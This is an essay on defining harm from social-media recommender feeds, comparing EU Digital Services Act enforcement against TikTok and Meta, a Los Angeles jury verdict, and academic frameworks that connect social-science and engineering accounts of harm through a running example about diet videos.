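The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) leaves much of the definition of harm to the companies. Article 34 requires platforms that the Commission has designated as very large to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" from the design and use of their services. These include foreseeable damage to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and the companies must consider how their recommenders contribute. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender. The Commission reviews the result and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

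*Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) describes the values that the Act protects as vaguely defined and contestable. The Act does not define addictive design. It mentions addictive behaviour only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that have no legal force of their own (Slaughter and May, *TikTok's "Addictive Design" Provisionally Found to Be a Breach of the DSA*, 2026). In a 2025 judgment involving Amazon, the EU's General Court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society but declined to adopt measurable criteria like those in financial regulation (Julian Morgan, *Press-Release Governance*, Verfassungsblog, 2026).

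The Act does not define "well-being" either. In *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri sort the main theories into four groups, which base well-being on objective goods, feelings, satisfied preferences, or what people are able to do. A user who enjoys the weight-loss videos that are making her ill is worse off if health is an objective good, but perhaps not if well-being depends on her feelings or preferences.

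A company's own staff are the first to fill these gaps. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok did so in its 2025 risk report. TikTok calls a run of similar videos "Concentrated Content" and accepts that it may damage well-being even if every video follows the rules. But TikTok did not rate that risk separately, so readers cannot tell how dangerous it thought forty diet videos were for a fourteen-year-old. It gave one set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also covers overuse, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated harm in this category as likely and fairly severe, and the risk that remained after its safeguards as "Medium".

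TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which breaks up runs of videos on themes that could become a problem if repeated. The report gives no figure for how much repetition is too much. To support the "Medium" rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm, suicide and dangerous challenges. As Isola notes, dispersion applies to videos that the rules allow, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether it works.

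The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, found similar gaps in other companies' assessments. It reported that Snap spent seven pages on well-being but largely discussed risks from content, and that Meta did not seriously consider how its own features could encourage harmful use.

### The Commission's three findings

The Commission's findings against TikTok in February, Meta in July and TikTok again in November are preliminary, so the companies can inspect the evidence and reply before any final decision. In each case the Commission accuses the company of assessing a risk badly and doing too little about it. The Act covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so the Commission can find a breach without showing that a particular user became ill.

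On 6 February the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), these features constantly reward users with new videos and put the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use and weaken self-control. The Commission said TikTok had ignored warning signs such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also said that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls required time and skill from parents. It based these views on TikTok's internal data and documents, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

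The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them.

The Commission announced its case against Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. It is much the same as the February case and uses the same types of evidence. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) adds that Meta disregarded information about how optimising reels and stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default and a recommender that depends less on engagement. Meta can now respond, and a separate investigation into whether its recommenders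 draw minors into "rabbit holes" is still open.

The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok is the closest any regulator has come to the running example. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (6 November 2026) describes a feed that shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission gave weight-loss videos as one example, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). The possible harms the Commission listed were sadness or anxiety, body dissatisfaction, lower self-esteem, and the worsening of existing eating disorders and other mental illnesses.

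The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. Officials would not reveal their testing methods because they feared platforms would game the tests.

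TikTok said the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works, and that it gave users direct control over what they saw (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to rely more on what users explicitly say they want. The invented three-video feed shows what this might do. The diet video came first with a score of 1.50 when finishing a video had a weight of 2. Cutting that weight to zero lowers its score to 0.10, behind the comedy sketch at 0.40 and the cooking lesson at 0.55. That would help someone who can't look away from diet videos but doesn't much like them. But if the user had a 60 per cent chance of tapping "like" on the diet video, instead of 10 per cent, it would score 0.60 and come first again.

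The Commission seems to define the harm in terms of people's health, but its remedy mainly follows their stated preferences. The remedy fits only some of the alleged harm, because people with eating disorders may sincerely ask for more diet videos. The Commission also wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly. This could reveal whether such users are still at risk, provided that the tests examine what users are shown as well as whether the controls work.

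### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial, identified in court documents as K.G.M., was 20 years old and had used social media compulsively since early childhood. TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants. On 25 March 2026 the jury blamed the two companies for her depression and anxiety, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

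The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each company. On the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), they had to decide whether YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M., and whether YouTube knew, or should have known, that its design was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way. The *Verdict Form* for Meta continues with questions about whether Meta failed to warn adequately of the danger, whether a reasonable platform designer or operator would have given a warning, and whether the failure to warn was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.

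The jurors answered yes to every question, by ten votes to two (Good Morning America, 2026). The questions didn't define "harm" or specify how the apps should have been designed. The jurors had to use their own idea of a reasonable design, much as they would in a case about a badly designed ladder.

The word "design" matters because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. K.G.M. argued that the companies had built their platforms to hook young users, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Showing only that other people's posts had upset her would not have been enough to win.

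Infinite scroll is easy to separate from content because it works the same way whether the next clip is about diets or woodwork. A recommender is harder to separate. Suppose the weight-loss user sued because the app had made her ill. Her lawyers would blame a design that repeats whatever she watches. The company would reply that the same design wouldn't have harmed her if she had watched woodwork, so the videos caused the harm. Both descriptions are accurate, and a court would have to decide which one matters. A user who lost sleep because she couldn't stop scrolling would have a much simpler case.

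The Commission can more easily accept that the harm comes from design and content together, because the Act requires companies to assess both. The Commission still treats the two differently. The February and July findings would apply even to an app that showed only woodworking videos, while the November finding depends on the subject of the repeated videos.

The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Meta's share of the $6 million total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and the case has gone to appeal.

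A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. The state had accused Meta of breaking its consumer protection laws, knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing information about child sexual exploitation. The case combined features of the other two. Lay jurors decided it, as in Los Angeles, but it concerned children across the state, and the money was a penalty rather than compensation for one person.

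### Regulation and liability as ways to define harm

A regulator and a jury can reach different conclusions about the same feed without either making a mistake. Suppose that a feed raises the share of girls who develop an eating disorder from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent, and that it protects nobody. Among a million girls who use it, 24,000 become ill, 4,000 of them because of the feed. That is a strong reason for a regulator to act. But if one of the 24,000 sues, the chance that the feed caused her illness is only one in six on these figures, and an American civil court normally requires her to show that it probably did. To win, she would also need evidence about herself, such as messages, medical records and a history of what the app showed her.

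Conversely, a jury could rightly find that a feature had hurt one person even if its average effect was zero. Lawsuits can thus reveal harms that don't show up in an average, but only for people who know they have been harmed and can find a lawyer. The fourteen-year-old who likes her diet videos may not see them as harmful, so she is unlikely to sue soon.

Regulation and liability differ less in practice than they are supposed to, with regulation working before the harm occurs and liability afterwards. TikTok had been operating in Europe for years when the Commission opened its investigation, and the November finding took two and a half more years. The Los Angeles verdict also matters for future cases, because it came in a bellwether, a test case meant to show how similar ones might go, and thousands are waiting. If 2,000 of them ended in awards of $6 million each, the total would be $12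 billion, about as much as the largest fine TikTok could face. Stokel-Walker reports that its parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and 6 per cent of that is about $11 billion.

An engineer can learn more about what to change from the Commission than from the jury. The jury found that something about the design was negligent, but did not identify which feature or how much safer the design should have been. A company might respond by adding a warning label, removing infinite scroll, or paying the damages and changing nothing. The Commission has specified that viewing time should no longer be used, but has not published an acceptable number of diet videos. The official who described the danger to reporters spoke of chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of similar videos, far more than it might take to harm a vulnerable teenager.

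The two processes also differ in who can check the reasoning. The Los Angeles jurors gave no reasons, but they heard evidence in a public trial, where Mark Zuckerberg and the head of Instagram testified. The Commission will have to give reasons if it reaches a final decision, but for now almost no one except the company has access to the file.

Much of the result may also be decided in private. Morgan argues that the preliminary findings make most sense as the first step in a negotiation, since the Act lets a company offer binding commitments instead of fighting. TikTok did this when the Commission investigated TikTok Lite, which gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. It agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently. The case ended quickly, but parents, teenagers and doctors had no obvious part in it, and nobody had to decide when rewarding people for watching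 videos becomes harmful.

### Are the duties too vague?

Morgan thinks platform design that profits from compulsive use does serious harm, but doubts that the Commission's case is lawful. Under EU law, an authority may punish a company only for breaking a rule that was clear and foreseeable at the time. A company told to reduce risks to well-being could not easily have worked out that it had to disable autoplay by default. The Commission could have issued guidelines on particular risks under Article 35. It has published some on protecting minors under a different article, but none on addictive design in general.

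Slaughter and May, which advises companies, makes the same objection more bluntly, arguing that the Commission seems to decide for itself when engagement becomes addiction. The firm also cites the Commission's own October 2024 review of consumer law, which found that no specific EU provision dealt with features "described as addictive design" and that this left legal uncertainty.

EDRi (2026), a European digital rights group, replies that the Act was designed for this kind of risk. A precise list of forbidden features would be easy to evade, because a company that could not use infinite scroll might invent another feature that is just as hard to stop using. *Making systemic risk assessments work* accepts that the Act is vague but argues that it creates a "virtuous loop", in which companies, auditors and regulators can work out better standards as they repeat the assessments.

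American negligence law is no more precise. The question "What would a reasonable platform designer have done?" is at least as open as "Were the measures effective?" Courts have long applied questions like it, but they have many precedents on products such as ladders and cars and very few on feeds. The loop also works only if somebody publishes the lessons from each round. The Commission took seventeen months to move from preliminary findings against X to a final decision. At the same pace, the November case against TikTok would end in April 2028, and appeals could easily add years.

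Critics are right that clearer rules should come first where possible, and the EU is starting to write some. In September the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Martin reports that officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The rule would be much easier to follow, but a company could comply by adding one trivial signal to a feed that otherwise ran on watch time.

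Baranowska and Malgieri propose a test that could make "well-being" more specific. A regulator would look for "attention abuse", measured by the time people spend and how intense the content and their responses to it are, and then for damage to autonomy, mental health or social participation. These are sensible things to measure, and the test would include harms that fall short of a diagnosis. But it sets no threshold for damage, so an official would still have to decide where to put one between a user who stays up late once a week and one who has stopped seeing her friends.

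### Lawful speech and uncertain causes

Another worry is that officials who can't ban a lawful video might suppress it by pressing a company to stop recommending it. Commission officials said the November case was not about removing content. But dispersion requires TikTok to sort videos by topic, and a company that could lose billions has good reason to define a risky topic broadly. A woman's account of recovering from anorexia might be classed as a body-image video and reach fewer of the people it could help.

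The Act partly meets this objection because companies must also assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A regulator could therefore ask TikTok how many recovery videos its classifier catches by mistake. Breaks, working controls and a lower weight on viewing time are safer still because they don't require anyone to label a topic. American companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects choosing and arranging posts as speech.

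How much harm the feeds cause is also uncertain. Slaughter and May reasonably ask whether the Commission will show that particular features harm people or only that the features and the harm are correlated. An analysis of 20,000 videos can be good evidence of what TikTok recommends, and psychiatrists can judge whether such a sequence is dangerous, but neither shows how many viewers it made ill. The Commission's published evidence is therefore stronger on the mechanism than on the harm. The Los Angeles jurors faced a similar difficulty in judging one person's depression, which could have had several causes, and two of the twelve were not persuaded.

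Baranowska and Malgieri reply that demanding proof of clinical addiction in every case would be as unreasonable as claiming that social media simply causes illness. They want regulators to look for compulsive use and its foreseeable consequences. That is a reasonable standard for a duty to reduce risk, especially as TikTok's own report accepted that repeated exposure could affect well-being. It would be too weak to establish that an app had made a particular person ill.

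Companies are also better placed than anyone to supply the missing evidence. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, which Bloomberg made public, about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users who didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. His death alone can't show that those changes would have saved him. But if TikTok assigned people to that group at random, it could compare millions of users who had the protection with millions who didn't, a comparison that regulators, juries and outside researchers have lacked.

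## How social scientists and engineers can work from one account

Suppose TikTok published that comparison, and it showed that fewer users became ill when the app protected them from repeated videos. An engineer would probably want to know how much stronger to make the protection. A sociologist might ask why so many fourteen-year-olds wanted to be thinner before they opened the app. Both questions are reasonable, but they lead to different work, and people in one field often can't use what the other produces.

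### One feed, two descriptions

Social scientists usually locate harm in relationships, institutions and history, while engineers locate it in items, users and objectives. Suppose the user with the weight-loss videos is fourteen. A sociologist might point out that her mother has always dieted, her coach weighs the team every Monday and her friends rate each other's photographs. Companies have sold slimming products to women for generations, and the app now sells her attention to advertisers. In this account, the feed is one of several places where she learns that people will like her more if she is thin.

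An engineer would describe a user who finishes 70 per cent of the diet videos she sees, and an objective function that therefore ranks those videos first. The harm might be defined as showing her forty diet videos a week when the limit is three, or as raising the chance that she will choose something in the harmful set.

| | Social description | Technical description |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm lies | In how her family, team and friends treat weight, and in businesses that profit from it | In certain items, or in a long run of similar ones |
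| Usual evidence | Interviews, medical history, months of observation | Logs, labels, A/B tests |
| What might help | The coach stops weighing the team | The app caps diet videos or gives less weight to finishing them |
| What it leaves out | Which videos she saw, in what order, and what a different ranking would have shown her | The coach, the mother, what the videos mean to her, and who had the right to set the cap |

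The company can't use the sociologist's description to decide which of two rankings would harm her less, because her mother, her coach and the slimming industry are the same under both. The cap would count as a success under the engineer's description even if her friends sent her the other thirty-seven videos by private message.

### Why software handles social life badly

Ackerman (2000) named this kind of mismatch the "social-technical gap" in *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*. The gap is the difference between the support people need from software in their social lives and the support engineers know how to build. CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work, the study of software that groups of people use together.

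The main example was P3P, a proposed privacy standard for the web. A user would tell her browser which uses of her data she accepted, and the browser would deal with each website on her behalf. Offline, people make such decisions with little effort. A professor might keep a home phone number from students but give it to a prized honours student for a consultation. For software to handle this, the professor would have to set up a category for students, a rule about them and an exception to the rule, all in advance.

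Ackerman traced the gap to software's lack of nuance, flexibility and ambiguity. Software makes fewer distinctions than people do, forces them to switch explicitly between roles they normally slip in and out of, and can't leave a matter half decided. A feed has the same limitations. The girl might watch one diet video to laugh at it with her sister, another because of something her coach said, and a third without knowing why, but the app records only that she finished all three.

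Ackerman thought it was wrong to blame engineers for not understanding people, because designers knew about the problem and researchers had been trying to solve it for at least 20 years. Ackerman also doubted that machine learning would solve it soon. Language models have since closed part of the gap, because they can usually distinguish a joke about dieting from advice to diet. But the coach's remark isn't in the video, so even a perfect reading of the video would miss it.

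Ackerman suggested looking for "first-order approximations", partial solutions with known trade-offs. A cap of three diet videos a week could be one, as long as everybody remembers what it misses. Ackerman also counted recommender systems as first-order approximations, because they only offered advice and left the user to act on it. That was a fair description of 1990s systems, but it poorly describes an app that starts the next video before the user has chosen anything.

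### Five ways to abstract too much

Programmers learn to treat a component as a black box, describing its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit leads to an "abstraction error" when the goal is social. Fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a criminal court, so software that does one job there can't be fair by itself. The same is true of harm, since what diet videos do to the girl depends partly on what happens at home and at practice. The table lists the five forms of the error, which the paper calls traps, with invented examples.

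| Trap | What goes wrong | Example on the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The model omits part of the system that produces the outcome | The team counts diet videos in the feed but not in private messages |
| Portability | A team reuses a tool in a setting it doesn't suit | A limit that worked for American adults goes live for Indian schoolgirls |
| Formalism | A formula stands in for a concept that people dispute | "Harm" comes to mean more than three diet videos a week |
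| Ripple effect | The tool changes how people behave | Creators call their diet videos "wellness" to avoid the cap |
| Solutionism | Nobody considers a remedy without technology | The team adjusts the ranking when the coach is the main problem |

Their example of framing comes from American courts, some of which use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. The makers might guarantee that racial disparities stay below a set level if the court uses particular cut-offs. But judges don't always follow the scores. If they ignore them more often for some defendants than for others, the guarantee may be worthless. Similarly, an app could keep its promise to show at most three diet videos in the main feed while the girl found thirty more by searching.

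The formalism trap is hard to escape by improving the formula, because people care about reasons and procedures as well as results. An employer breaks the law by dismissing a woman because of her sex but not by dismissing her for a lawful reason, though she loses her job either way. Similarly, an app might show a user fewer diet videos because she asked it to or because an advertiser did, and the number of videos would be the same in both cases.

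Selbst and colleagues advise designers to consider the traps in reverse order, so that a team first asks whether it should build anything. If it goes ahead, it should draw the boundary of the system around at least one social element as well as a technical one. For example, a team might study the ranking together with what teenagers search for and send to each other. But a system fitted to one setting won't fit the next, and programmers are trained to admire code that works anywhere. A court can have its own tool, but an app in a hundred countries would need many versions, and small countries would probably get whatever the company had built for large ones.

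UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns these ideas into practical questions for developers, including whether a technology will elevate values that people can quantify and devalue the others. Publishing such questions is useful, but it doesn't show that any team changed a product because of them.

### A list that both sides can read

Stray and colleagues tried to combine the two accounts by writing a single account together. The 2022 version had 21 authors, who worked at universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, among other places. Their fields included recommender engineering, law, psychology and journalism.

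Stray and colleagues combined four earlier lists, which came from a survey of AI ethics policies, the BBC's research with its users, a collection of well-being measures and a process for ethical design. According to the 2024 version, 29 of the roughly 40 people they then consulted gave their backgrounds. Of these, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all were based in the United States. To offset this, Stray and colleagues drew on feminist ethics of care and on African philosophy about the bonds between people. That was sensible, but it is a weak substitute for consulting people in places such as Lagos about how their feeds affect them.

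The 2024 list has 32 values under six themes, and the table in its appendix makes it useful to both social scientists and engineers. For each value, the table gives an interpretation, a possible indicator and a possible design. Under agency, the interpretation is that a platform should help users achieve their goals and not manipulate them for someone else's benefit. One indicator is agreement with the statement "It is easy for me to stick to my aims and accomplish my goals", and the suggested design is a set of controls over the recommender. A psychologist could see that the indicator might fail for the girl, who could strongly agree with the statement because she was sticking to a starvation diet. The psychologist could then propose a better question without knowing how ranking works.

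They also describe how a company might build one value, political diversity, into a news recommender:

1. The team looks for unintended consequences. It studies earlier attempts to make people more tolerant by showing them other views, including the failures, and tests whether its own readers reject such material.
2. It develops a metric from raters' answers to a question such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?"
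3. It compares designs, such as linking to other viewpoints below each article or changing the ranking.
4. It builds one of them. Diversity belongs to a list and not to any single article, so the system may have to score whole lists, which is slower and more expensive.
5. It tests the change on old data and then on a small group of users. If engagement falls, staff negotiate over whether the extra diversity is worth it.
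6. It sets guardrails, so that later changes can't quietly undo the improvement.
7. It keeps monitoring, with surveys about political hostility and with ethnographic research, in which researchers study what becoming "more tolerant" means in people's lives.

Social scientists have plenty to do in this process, especially at the beginning and the end. But it starts only after somebody has decided that diversity should have priority, and Stray and colleagues call that decision a major open problem. The process also assumes that readers currently see too little diversity and that seeing more would make them tolerant, and they admit that the evidence for both is mixed. The monitoring in the last step could show that the lists had become more diverse but that readers had not become more tolerant. The team would then need to be willing to reopen the first two steps, even though it would already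 have a working product to defend.

The synthesis mostly codifies what its writers had already seen inside companies, so it is hard to credit it with changing them. Facebook had asked users whether posts were worth their time, and YouTube had surveyed people about its recommendations. Companies can train a model to predict how each user would answer such a question and then rank by the prediction, which lets a small survey influence everyone's feed. Editors at the Swedish public broadcaster rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. In a smaller project, several kinds of stakeholder helped build a system that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. Stray later helped run the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested value-based feeds on real accounts through a browser extension rather than in any platform's own product.

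The synthesis also shows what can go wrong when the two sides work separately. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. Under EU law, profiling includes using personal data to assess someone's preferences or interests, so even Twitter's old chronological feed may not qualify, because it depends on whom the user has chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues suggest requiring a feed that uses only people's explicit choices, which is probably closer to what the lawmakers wanted.

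### Room for objection at every stage

Dobbe and colleagues are more concerned with who can challenge a system than with what goes on the list. They divide development into four activities that a team keeps returning to, each involving a tension that mathematics can't resolve. The team decides what the system is for and whom it serves (specification), decides what it can represent (featurisation), sets its parameters (optimisation) and puts it into use among people (integration).

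| Activity | The tension | A question for the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Including enough people to earn trust, while still agreeing on something workable | Do former patients help to define the problem, and who decides if they disagree? |
| Featurisation | Leaving out something important, or modelling something the system shouldn't | Should the app estimate whether a user has an eating disorder? |
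| Optimisation | Meeting the specification, and also behaving safely in real use | The limit holds in tests, but do users get round it? |
| Integration | Letting people leave, and letting them be heard if they stay | Can she quit without losing her friends, and does anybody act on complaints? |

They want channels for dissent at every stage. They define dissent as deliberate feedback that is unlike what the system has received before and that challenges the basis of the design. Tapping "not interested" is ordinary feedback, because the designers planned for it. A group of parents who say that the app should not guess which children are ill are dissenting, and no button can record their objection. Someone at the company with the power to change the specification has to read it.

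If the parents and the company can't agree, Dobbe and colleagues say that not building the system should remain an option. They don't say how much dissent is enough to stop a project, and a single objector could hardly be allowed to veto everything. The option is also less clear for an app that already exists. If the company drops its plan to detect eating disorders, the girl still gets the engagement ranking she had before, which nobody ever asked the parents about.

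The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no trial of it on a working system. Dobbe and colleagues leave its use in particular fields to later work. They acknowledge the main obstacle, which is that a few technology companies control much of AI development and developers are subject to the hierarchy above them. An engineer could already bring their questions to a design meeting, but they say that getting the company to accept the answers would take democratic oversight from outside.

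### A complaint about the research itself

Academic researchers don't have a boss who wants more watch time, but *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) argues that for the most part they haven't used that freedom to study harm more fully. The title refers to a 2011 blog post by Xavier Amatriain, who complained that researchers treated star ratings as evenly spaced. Someone who gives three films one, two and five stars has ranked them, but the last gap need not be three times as big as the first.

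Researchers now rely less on stars, but Said and colleagues think the underlying mistake persists. Most experiments hide part of a log of past behaviour and score an algorithm on how well it predicts the hidden part. Suppose the girl's next ten videos in the log were all about diets. An algorithm that recommends ten diet videos and gets eight right scores 80 per cent. Another recommends five diet videos, four of them right, and five about nursing, so it scores 40 per cent. She might have loved the nursing videos, but they count as errors because the old feed never offered her any. Statistical corrections for what the old system showed can't fully solve this, because the log doesn't contain her response to videos she never saw.

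In a review of research on evaluation from 2017 to 2022, 32 per cent of papers used a single metric and more than 70 per cent used three or fewer. Nearly half used a single dataset, and MovieLens is among the most common. Even Chee and colleagues, who paid unusual attention to harm in their model of changing tastes, tested it on MovieLens ratings and simulated users. The same algorithm can also give different results in different software packages, sometimes by more than the improvement a paper reports.

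Said and colleagues ask for six changes:

- varied datasets from varied settings
- evaluation by outcomes that matter to people, as well as by accuracy
- full reporting of data preparation, settings, computing power and code
- attention to energy use
- honesty about noisy data and unstable preferences
- a plain statement of the human or social goal, and of how the technical work serves it

They also want researchers to design experiments that explain when, why and for whom an idea works, and they blame publishers and reviewers for rewarding small gains and impressive mathematics instead. They report that reviewers have rejected the premise of human-centred papers because those papers didn't improve an algorithm. This claim rests on their own experience, which is weaker evidence than the figures on metrics, but it is believable given how narrow the published work is.

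The field has made some progress. A 2024 workshop called AltRecSys invited negative results and criticism of the field's assumptions, and two other workshops cover norms and social good. Platforms named POPROX and Informfully help researchers run studies with real users, and the field's annual competition in 2024 judged news recommenders on more than accuracy. But according to Said and colleagues, researchers have yet to adopt such platforms consistently, and standard practice has changed little. Their paper appeared at a workshop held alongside the main conference, as this kind of criticism tends to.

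### Can a criticism be useful if nobody can measure it?

An engineer could reply that they can't implement a criticism without a measurable change to make. "Diet culture harms girls" may be true, but an engineer can't tell from it whether the weight on finishing a video should be 2 or 1. "Epistemic humility", another of Said and colleagues' requests, is just as hard to put into code.

Social scientists have the opposite complaint, that once a team has a measure, the measure replaces the concern it was meant to track. Selbst and colleagues give an example from sentencing. There are at least seven reasons for punishing people, including deterrence and rehabilitation, but a score that predicts reoffending mainly serves the aim of keeping dangerous people locked up. A court that relies on the score may gradually forget the other aims without anyone deciding to drop them. In the same way, a team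 might move on to another problem because its dashboard shows that girls now see an average of 2.8 diet videos a week, even though the girls are still skipping lunch.

The engineers are right that a ranking model needs numbers, but much of what a company does isn't ranking. In *Not Just Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues (2024) set out a sequence in which a team states the goal, then decides how to observe it, and only then picks a remedy, which can be an editorial decision, a new design or a change in what staff work on. Some services already use "compassionate search", which sends people who search for distressing subjects to material that experts helped to prepare. Ekstrand and colleagues also note that fairness research often skips the first stage, assuming that someone has already supplied a definition and that the only task left is to optimise for it.

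Engineers can address some criticisms with a rule, without measuring anything. If a company would wrong a girl by guessing, without her knowledge, that she was ill, engineers can choose not to build a classifier that makes such guesses. They routinely follow similar rules, such as those on passwords and payment details.

When the criticism is about an outcome, however, the critic should also give the engineer a prediction that a team can test. A sociologist who says that a cap on diet videos misses the point might predict that the girls would see fewer diet videos but skip just as many meals.

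A shared account could therefore start from the three columns in Stray and colleagues' appendix and add three more: what the measure leaves out, what result would show it had failed, and who can demand a review. For the diet videos, the concern would be that girls are becoming preoccupied with their weight. The indicators would be skipped meals and what girls say in interviews, and the design would be a cap of three videos a week. The sociologist would note that the measure leaves out coaches, families and private messages. The psychologist would count the measure as a failure if girls saw fewer videos but did not skip fewer meals.

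Suppose that after three months, diet videos have fallen from forty a week to three, but the girls still skip two meals a week on average, the same as girls without the cap. The team agreed beforehand that this result would count as failure, so it can't report the cap as a success, however good the dashboard looks. In interviews, the girls explain that they now send each other the videos. The team could start reading private messages, which would be a serious intrusion, or leave the rest of the problem to schools and doctors. The last column matters as much as the others, because the psychologist's warning will have no effect if only the product manager can reopen the decision.

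### Data, money and careers

Nothing in such a table is technically difficult, so other obstacles probably explain why few teams use one. One obstacle is access to data. In 2024 Stray and colleagues listed the objections that companies raise to outside research: privacy, security, intellectual property, competition and cost. Some of these objections are genuine. For example, an outside auditor may be worse than the company at protecting personal records.

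Researchers without access have to improvise. The Wall Street Journal set up 100 automated TikTok accounts that watched only videos on particular topics, but real people don't behave like that. Records of what volunteers actually browse are more realistic, yet they can't show whether social media makes people depressed or depressed people use it more. Answering many of the important questions requires an experiment on the platform itself, usually with the company's help. Poor access helps explain the engineers' complaint, because a sociologist who has never seen how the feed responds to a change can hardly say which change to make.

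Company incentives are a harder cause to fix. In the seven-step process, a fall in engagement leads to a negotiation among employees, and the girl's parents take no part in it. Social scientists inside the company can see the data, but they have to make their case to people whose targets may depend on watch time. Several of the people who worked on the synthesis were employed by companies that run large recommenders. This gave the group knowledge that outsiders lack, but may also have made it less likely to ask whether some of those recommenders should exist.

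University careers push in the same direction. A doctoral student can test a new algorithm on MovieLens in a few weeks, while a study of how a feed affects teenagers' eating might take years, need a clinic's cooperation and find nothing. Said and colleagues acknowledge that human-centred work often takes more time and money. Few young researchers will risk such work if reviewers mark it down for not improving an algorithm.

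Of the three causes, academic rewards should be the easiest to change, because journals and conferences don't need a company's permission. They could require researchers who report a reduction in harm to specify whose harm was reduced and to include evidence beyond a count of recommended items. They could also publish careful studies that find no effect, such as one in which a cap on diet videos made no difference to viewers' health. An engineer planning a similar cap would learn more from that result than from another small gain on the MovieLens dataset.
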